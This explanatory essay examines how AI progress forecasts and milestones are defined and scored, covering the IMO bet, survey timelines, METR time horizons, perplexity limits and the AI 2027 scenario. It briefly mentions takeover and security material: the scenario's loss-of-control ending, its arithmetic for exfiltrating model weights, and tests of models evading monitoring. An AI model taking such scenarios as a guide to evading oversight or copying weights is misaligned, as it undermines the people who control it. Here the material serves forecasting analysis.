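In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, were arguing about how suddenly AI would progress. They looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and found one about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in early 2022, gives their final probabilities. Christiano put the chance of an AI being able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years.

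Both men thought that gold was unlikely, and in July 2025 it happened. With Yudkowsky at exactly 16 percent, the log scores are

ln 0.08 = −2.53 for Christiano

ln 0.16 = −1.83 for Yudkowsky

Their scores differ by 0.69, the natural logarithm of two, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on this sort of question. Christiano had worked this out beforehand and called it one bit of "epistemic credit", though he thought it reasonable to adjust by less because neither of them had studied the subject carefully. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave gold a 2.3 percent probability, which scores −3.77, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent, which scores −2.45.

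In 2022, formal proof was the obvious candidate for a route to IMO gold. In a formal language such as Lean, you write every step of a proof so precisely that a computer can check it, which gives an AI a reliable signal of whether it has succeeded. An OpenAI paper on solving formal problems prompted Christiano's post. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he says he took his terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition researchers proposed in 2019 in which the AI would both receive the problems and answer them in Lean.

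Commenters on the bet also mostly imagined specialised tools. A jury member from a Romanian contest thought that existing algebra programs could solve most Olympiad geometry once somebody had translated the problem. The jury member argued that a dedicated system could win gold in a lucky year while still being far from able to solve the hardest combinatorics problem. Christiano agreed that this kind of luck mattered, which is why he rated winning gold twice as likely as solving the hardest problem.

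For a while the expected method seemed to be working. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and its geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language for the programs, and one solution took three days.

A year later, OpenAI announced a gold-level score from a general-purpose language model. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the statement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei. He said the model had the same two sessions as the students, read the official problems, used no tools or internet and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. He also stressed that OpenAI hadn't relied on a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Google DeepMind reached the same score that month,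 also in ordinary language. Soon afterwards, the start-up Harmonic announced that its system had matched that score with formal proofs, solving five of the six problems in Lean.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky put a probability on the route. Suppose that someone who gave gold 16 percent had also thought there was a 75 percent chance that, if it came, it would come first through formal proof. That leaves 4 percent for gold by way of ordinary language, and the score splits like this:

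ln 0.16 + ln 0.25 = −1.83 − 1.39 = −3.22

Most of the forecasting error still came from doubting that AI would have the capability at all. The people who expected it to use formal proof were wrong about the method, but they would have been nearly as surprised if they had predicted only the capability.

The terms of the bet could have caused more trouble. The Grand Challenge required a formal proof from an open-source system, and OpenAI's model met neither condition. Yudkowsky had complained in advance that the open-source rule was a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the forecast resolve as false even if the capability existed. It was also somewhat unclear whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of 2025. Christiano treated the bet as one about function, which is what both men had really meant, and accepted that an AI had achieved gold. A prediction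 market on the question also resolved as yes.

Christiano's 4 percent forecast about the hardest problem did better, partly because of its wording. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students managed. But Christiano's rule was to use problem 3 instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. In 2025 the gold-level models all failed on problem 6. According to Planned Obsolescence, several AI systems got a perfect score in 2026, a year after the forecast's deadline.

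The route also affects what you should learn from the result. Christiano had said that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) from 25 percent to perhaps 40. He would also raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because gold would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on a "slow march of smooth ML scaling". That inference makes more sense if a small team wins gold by finally working on a neglected field like theorem proving than if a general model wins because general models have been getting better at everything. So although Christiano was forecasting a capability, the conclusions he planned to draw from it depended on an assumption about the mechanism.

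Formal proof has mattered more for research than for the Olympiad. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics by August 2026, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. Olympiad judges already know how to solve the problems, so they can mark an answer by reading it. An automatic check is much more valuable for the first proof of an open question, because nobody has a known solution to compare it with. A 2022 prediction that formal proof would be central to AI mathematics would have looked wrong in July 2025 but much closer to right a year later.

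## How should an AI timeline be stated?

Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle their bet because the Olympiad has a date and a marking scheme. Most AI timelines are about something less clearly defined, such as "human-level AI", and give a spread of dates rather than a yes or no. Forecasters have to choose a milestone before they argue about dates, and a small change in its wording can move the median date by decades.

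### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do everyone's work. Some respondents get a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others get one about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50 percent chance:

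| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 survey had 2,778. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and others also give 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations as the dates for a 10 percent chance.

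An occupation seems to be a set of tasks. If so, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the dates in the second column should never be later than those in the first. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests some explanations for why they are. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, people who got the question about occupations had to think about particular jobs first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists these as truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, after which respondents had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

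The list of jobs seems the more likely cause of the 70-year gap. Disruption could explain a gap that large only if the researchers thought a catastrophe for science quite probable. It's easier to believe that "every task" made them think of typical tasks, while the list made them think of surgery. The question about occupations also included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap unless they ignored it.

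AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that half the survey respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, while the others gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. People asked about fixed years tend to give later forecasts. The article also suggests giving a range instead of a single median. For the date when full automation becomes possible, the range it draws from the experts' answers runs from 2048 to 2103.

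The word "every" sets a strict standard in either question. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The median answer was 21.5 percent at the time. Respondents gave even odds that AI could do 90 percent within 25 years and 99 percent within 50. They therefore expected the rise from 90 to 99 percent to take as long as the rise from 21.5 to 90, so anyone who quotes "2043" or "2068" from this survey needs to say which percentage the date refers to.

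### Capability, economic effect and design

All these questions are about capability. A timeline can also use an economic effect or a design as its milestone:

- Capability: AI can do any job that people do at a computer, as well as a professional and for less money.
- Economic effect: world output grows by 20 percent in a year.
- Design: a company trains a model with 10²⁸ arithmetic operations.

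The same person can reasonably give very different dates for "transformative AI" depending on how it is defined. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public how AI would affect the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year. These people have long timelines if the term means explosive growth, though some of them may have short ones if it refers to what the machines can do.

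Statistical offices will measure an economic milestone anyway, but regulation or a shortage of electricity could delay it. A design milestone is easy to judge if companies publish the figures, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do, which is usually what people want to know.

### Starting from the inputs

The most influential AI timeline of the early 2020s used training computation, a design quantity, to predict an economic effect. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on "biological anchors". She defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, and asked when somebody could afford the computation to train it.

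Cotra began by asking how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used biology to suggest answers. A human brain performs the equivalent of very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about 10⁹ seconds to reach adulthood, so a "lifetime" of learning comes to about 10²⁴ operations. The nervous systems of all our ancestors, back to the first animals with neurons, may have performed about 10⁴¹ operations, which is 10¹⁷ times as many.

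Most of her weight went on anchors in between, which assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain. For these,

training computation = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term is the uncertain one. If a network can learn from predicting the next word, a data point takes about a second. If it gets feedback only after finishing a project, a data point could take days or years. Cotra used a short, a medium and a long version, each requiring about a thousand times as much compute as the one before. She gave them weights of 20, 30 and 15 percent. She gave 5 percent to the lifetime anchor, 10 percent to the evolution anchor, and 10 percent to an anchor based on the size of the human genome. The remaining 10 percent was for the possibility that all of these estimates were too low.

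She then projected that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars by 2025 and then double every two years until it hit a ceiling. These projections give the first year somebody could afford each possible requirement. Her median year was about 2050.

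Spending went roughly as she expected. Outside estimates put the most expensive training runs in 2025 at around half a billion dollars. Algorithms improved much faster than she expected. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months.

Suppose a model needs ten billion times more computation than anyone can afford today, and that spending has no ceiling. If spending doubles every two years, and the price of computation and the amount the algorithms require each halve every two and a half years, the model becomes affordable in about 26 years. If the amount the algorithms require halves every eight months instead, and the other rates stay the same, it takes about 14 years.

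Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that a brain and a computer program use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and expected human-level machines around 2010. Yudkowsky's objection seems right about the anchors. A range of 17 orders of magnitude doesn't constrain the date much, and the forecast depends mostly on how the anchors are weighted. But the method did lead Cotra to take seriously the idea that people might build human-level machines by spending more on existing kinds of network, when many experts thought this absurd.

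In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040, partly because she had changed the milestone. She was now picturing a more specific and somewhat lower bar, AI that could automate research and development.

### Starting from measured performance

You can also forecast by measuring what present models do and extending the trend, instead of asking what a future model would cost. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given probability. The time horizon isn't how long the model can run by itself, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

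METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls off with length, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

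A model's chance of success is one half when the task length *t* equals its horizon *h*. If *β* is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of 10 hours or less.

Near its time horizon, where a model succeeds about half the time overall, it still passes some tasks consistently and fails others consistently. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

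METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, but every 130.8 days since 2023. *METR time horizons now 10x year* took the faster recent rate as a hint that AGI was about three years away, but expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. The slowdown forecast was based on a mechanism, and the slowdown hadn't come by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update that month put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still growth of about ten times a year.

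The trend has been hard to keep up with even for people who study it. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the best horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40. A model that came out within weeks already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and the working week in the November update is at the top of her range. (METR had changed the tasks by then, so this isn't an exact score.)

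Suppose the milestone is a working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching that from a 40-hour horizon takes 5.6 doublings. The horizon gets there in the summer of 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or at the end of 2029 if it doubles at the slower rate of once every 196.5 days.

Errors in the horizon matter less for the date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in METR's estimates of human task times would affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which at the current rate shifts the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Another kind of error could matter more, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test it. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the longest tasks would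 look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

Increasing task length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Someone who fitted a trend line through the easier range would have overestimated AI progress.

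The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Long tasks are expensive to test on people, and METR sometimes has to use an expert's guess instead of a measured time.

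The tasks are also unusually tidy. They come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and the people METR hires know no more about the project than a new contractor would. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when they had to use judgment. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes the words "are getting harder to measure". A date for a 2,000-hour horizon is therefore a date for very long, well-specified software tasks. The date when AI could run a laboratory may be earlier or later, and needs a separate estimate.

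### Inputs and measurements together

The AI Futures Model uses both approaches. It projects inputs, as Cotra did. It multiplies the computation used in training by the efficiency of the software to get "effective compute", so a company can make progress by buying chips or by finding better algorithms. It then uses METR's trend to convert effective compute into a time horizon, which replaces Cotra's biological anchors with something people have measured. In the model, the Automated Coder arrives when the horizon gets long enough.

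The model also includes a feedback loop that a straight line leaves out. As AI does more of the coding, researchers can run more experiments, software efficiency grows faster, and the next model arrives sooner. Further progress depends on how well AI chooses which experiments to run, a skill the modellers call research taste. The computation available for experiments limits all of this. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 that gives some evidence of the loop's size. The study found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

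The model's user has to supply inputs that nobody knows, especially the horizon at which coding is fully automated and whether each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. Uncertainty about these inputs can move the date by years, but at least it is visible. The model uses mechanisms only as evidence for the dates, as the chip engineer did with leaking transistors.

### When the test stops standing for the function

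A milestone needs a test, and tests of AI go out of date quickly. One benchmark measures whether AI can reproduce the results of published research. According to an essay on AI development that 53AI reposted, AI succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A forecaster who had used this benchmark to define automated research would have had to declare the milestone reached while people were still choosing the research questions.

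Metaculus's best-known AGI questions have had more peculiar trouble. The question about "weakly general" AI, from 2020, asks for a single system that meets four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, awarded by an annual chatbot contest.
- It scores at least 90 percent on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
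- It scores in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so the question refers to a prize that nobody can win. GPT-4 scored in the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics in 2023, but a model trained on much of the internet has presumably seen more than the ten SAT exams the question allows. That limit fails the substitution test, and so does the limit on hours of play. When the question was written, these limits were a sensible way to exclude programs built for a single exam or game. A few years later, they could exclude a system that does much more than pass exams.

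Metaculus's companion question, which drops the word "weakly", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, score highly on APPS and MMLU, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from its parts. People often quote the forecast from either question as Metaculus's date for AGI. The harder question's date depends partly on progress in robot hands, which matters to a furniture manufacturer but not to someone worried about AI that writes computer viruses.

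### The argument over perplexity

A dispute that began in November 2026 shows what can go wrong with a much better measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should track perplexity, a measure of how well their models predict text, and he published OpenAI's own figures. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure but didn't say where the first limit should be (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

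Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage known as pretraining. The model's log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is its average log score over a long text with the minus sign dropped, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

This has real attractions for a forecaster. There's no ceiling that models will reach next year, as with an exam, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it is excellent for research and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects to using it as the basis for a limit. One reason is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards.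 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, gives OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in those years. Since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times faster than before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra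 and Denain, 2026), but the capability index hasn't sped up to match.

So the capability that corresponds to a given perplexity keeps changing. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how fast, using 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of 13.3. If that holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A forecast that linked a capability to a particular perplexity would also go out of date at about half the overall rate.

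Kaplan's other main objection is that perplexity is easy to game. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a company could let it get worse, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining, and still sell an equally good product. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be brilliant. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, even if everyone is honest. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which makes each piece easier to predict.

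Pachocki also forecasts "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. If log-perplexity keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, the company would reach that range in early 2027. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, it would get there in spring 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Until someone can predict this, perplexity is useful evidence for a timeline but can't be the milestone.

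Kaplan would combine perplexity with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but none is perfect. On Anthropic's index, for example, Claude models ran in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models ran in their public one, so a difference of a few points between the two companies' models doesn't mean much.

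### Counting operations

Kaplan's post also weakened the case for using training compute, another popular stand-in for capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

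机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. This threshold is based on an assumption about mechanism, that dangerous capabilities will come from very large training runs. It was a reasonable guess and easy to check, but it gets worse as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then what took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 takes about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵, but at that rate of improvement, it would also need to be lowered within a few years.

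The same arithmetic applies to timelines. At that rate of improvement, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 achieve as much as about 5 × 10²⁸ with the algorithms of 2020. On Cotra's original assumption, the equivalent is only about 5 × 10²⁶. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how many chips companies will buy and still disagree a hundredfold about how much those chips will accomplish. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments need so much of it. So forecasters should keep counting chips, but as an input to research rather than as the milestone.

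### One question, rewritten

"When will we have AGI?" has nearly all of these problems. Somebody who is really asking when AI could replace skilled people on long projects might write this instead:

*When will an AI system first be able to do a month-long freelance software job to a professional standard, for no more than a professional would charge?*

The resolution criteria could be:

- **The jobs.** Thirty clients each provide a job that a freelancer finished in the past year, which took between 120 and 200 hours and has never been published.
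- **The conditions.** The system gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and may ask the client questions.
- **The standard.** At least 24 of the 30 clients accept the result without asking anyone to repair it.
- **The method.** Any program or combination of programs counts, however its developers trained it, but no person may help with the work.
- **Availability.** Unreleased systems count if outside evaluators have run the trial. Whether anyone buys the system doesn't matter.
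- **The fallback.** If nobody has run such a trial in a given year, five engineers named in advance decide by majority whether any system would have passed.

The rule about unreleased systems matters more than it used to. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index and its best public model scored 179.4, so internal and public models could reach a milestone months apart.

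Forecasters should give the years by which they think the milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, and the probability that it won't arrive by 2045. They should also give the probability that it will arrive by the end of 2028 and by the end of 2032. If the two sets of answers don't fit on one curve, the form of the question is affecting them, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys. A separate question can cover whether the developers of a system that passes started by training a model to predict text.

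Running the trial would mean paying for thirty month-long jobs and asking the clients to be very patient, which is one reason people settle for benchmarks. The result would also apply only to software, so a timeline for surgeons would need a separate question about surgery.

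## How much mechanism should an AI scenario contain?

A timeline can give a date for a milestone without explaining how anyone reaches it. A scenario tells a connected story, so it can hardly avoid mechanisms. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to machines that surpass people at every task by the end of 2027. It includes details such as how many operations each model took to train, how Chinese spies copied one of them, and that a staffer drafted a memo for the president. It has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing and humanity loses everything.

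### Why the writers put the detail in

Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". They wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments on drafts from more than 100 people. They found that writing out the full scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was.

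The theft of OpenBrain's model shows how mechanism can make a scenario more useful. The model takes up 2.5 terabytes, and the spies copy it in pieces from 25 servers, about 100 gigabytes from each. At just under a gigabyte a second, each piece takes a couple of minutes to transfer, and all 25 together use about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity. A writer who stopped at "China steals the model" might have missed that the copying could finish before anyone reacted. A security manager can use this arithmetic even if no such theft ever happens. For example, limiting the data centre's total outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second would make copying the model take about three days.

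Detail also gives critics something to disagree with. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Scott Alexander, the blogger who turned the scenario into a readable story, as hoping that people would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own. Lunt thought the predictions were way off and wrote an alternative. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* goes through the story line by line, beginning with the claim that by early 2026 AI would make OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 percent faster, which it calls plausible but too soon. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) accepted nearly everything up to the end of 2026, but disagreed from January 2027, when a model called Agent-2 more or less automates AI research. People who argue only about whether AGI is "near" seldom find out where their forecasts diverge.

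### Ten likely details make an unlikely story

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although relations would be suspended in every future where both events happened. In their more famous experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

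The invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break easier to imagine, but it was also one more thing that had to happen. Suppose that a scenario contains ten details, and that each has an 80 percent chance of coming true if all the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A scenario that combines ten likely predictions can have only an 11 percent chance of happening.

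Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, was reminded of Linda and did a harsher calculation. He supposed that the darker ending needed eight independent things to happen, each with a 5 percent chance, and got about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that he was much more likely to be hit by an asteroid. But the steps in the story aren't independent. A company that has automated its programming, for example, has a much better chance of automating the rest of its research. If the first step still has a 5 percent chance, but each of the other seven has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is

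0.05 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.0004

That is ten million times higher, though still only about 1 in 2,600.

A more serious problem is that the outcome may not need all the steps. Marcus's list of longshots includes a new way for models to reason and some very specific political decisions, and AI could become dangerous without either. His calculation is a good reason to doubt this exact story but a much weaker reason to doubt superhuman AI, which could arrive in many other ways.

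Marcus is more convincing about dates. He points out that if one necessary step is late, everything after it moves back. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* noticed a related problem with writing a story one likely step at a time. A step can run late by far more than it can finish early, because it can't take less than no time. Suppose each of five steps has a 60 percent chance of taking six months and a 40 percent chance of taking eighteen. Someone who always chooses the likelier duration will write a story that lasts two and a half years, but the chance that all five steps go that quickly is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The most likely total is four and a half years, because the most likely number of slow steps is two.

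Kokotajlo and colleagues knew that their story was on the fast side. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that when they published, 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, one of them describes how they chose the technical breakthroughs. No particular breakthrough is likely in any particular month, so a writer who always picked the most likely event might never include one. The team thought there would probably be some breakthroughs, so they included the best candidates, even if each had less than an even chance of arriving so soon. That seems a sensible way to write a story, but it means the mechanisms are partly examples of the kind of thing that might happen, and readers can't tell that from the story itself.

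### A story as a measuring stick

AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, recommends writing a detailed scenario, waiting, and then checking whether events are roughly following it, without expecting every detail to come true. If they are, you estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust your forecast.

In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the things it could measure were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The story's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, fills 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

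The predictions cover capabilities, methods, the inputs to AI development and the impact on everyone else. Here are some of each, with what had happened by the time of the group's gradings in 2026:

| Kind of claim | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Capability | 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 | About 62% in late September and 70% in October, on a revised version of the test |
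| Input | A public model trained with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025 | Probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, but companies keep the figures secret |
| Impact | Leading company's yearly revenue at $18bn by the end of 2025 | About $20bn |
| Impact | Leading company worth $500bn in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Impact | China begins merging its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
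| Method | Models that never stop learning, January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Method | Reasoning in a form people can't read, March 2027 | Not yet due |

The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise 13 points, from 72 to 85 percent, but it rose only 2.5. *Checking in on AI-2027* instead credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82 percent at the end of September and concluded that the prediction was a few weeks late. That score came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel. The scenario specified the test, the score and the date, but not how many attempts the AI could have.

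The 65 percent also depends on how you average. AI Futures Project averaged within each category first and got between 58 and 66 percent. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The main reason is that 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing, which mostly grew on schedule. So in 2025 the inputs stayed closer to schedule than the benchmark scores did, perhaps because people can see a data centre under construction a year before it opens.

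The worst result was for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The blog Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast, and took the grade to mean that it was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. Two people who wrote the scenario replied that its starting estimate was too high. AI Futures Project explains that when they wrote it, METR hadn't yet published its experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools. By the end of 2025, the group thought uplift was at about the level the scenario had mistakenly started from. The scenario therefore got the level badly wrong but may have been nearly right about the rate of change. It predicted an uplift of 1.9 times for the end of 2026. That is close to METR's finding in November that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, though the two measures aren't quite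 the same.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace, with 75 as the central figure. The rise from 65 to 75 can't be read simply as faster progress, because they had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They judged the story's "Coding Automation" section, set in early 2026, to be very accurate. "China Wakes Up", set in the middle of the year, was less accurate. China's best models were about seven months behind, close to the six months in the story, but there was no sign that the government had combined its companies' research. The biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would be thinking about AI.

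An independent tracker covers 53 of the scenario's predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as impossible to test yet. So 27 of the 53 (51 percent) were at least on track, or 61 percent excluding those that couldn't be tested yet. The "emerging" category covers predictions that may never come true.

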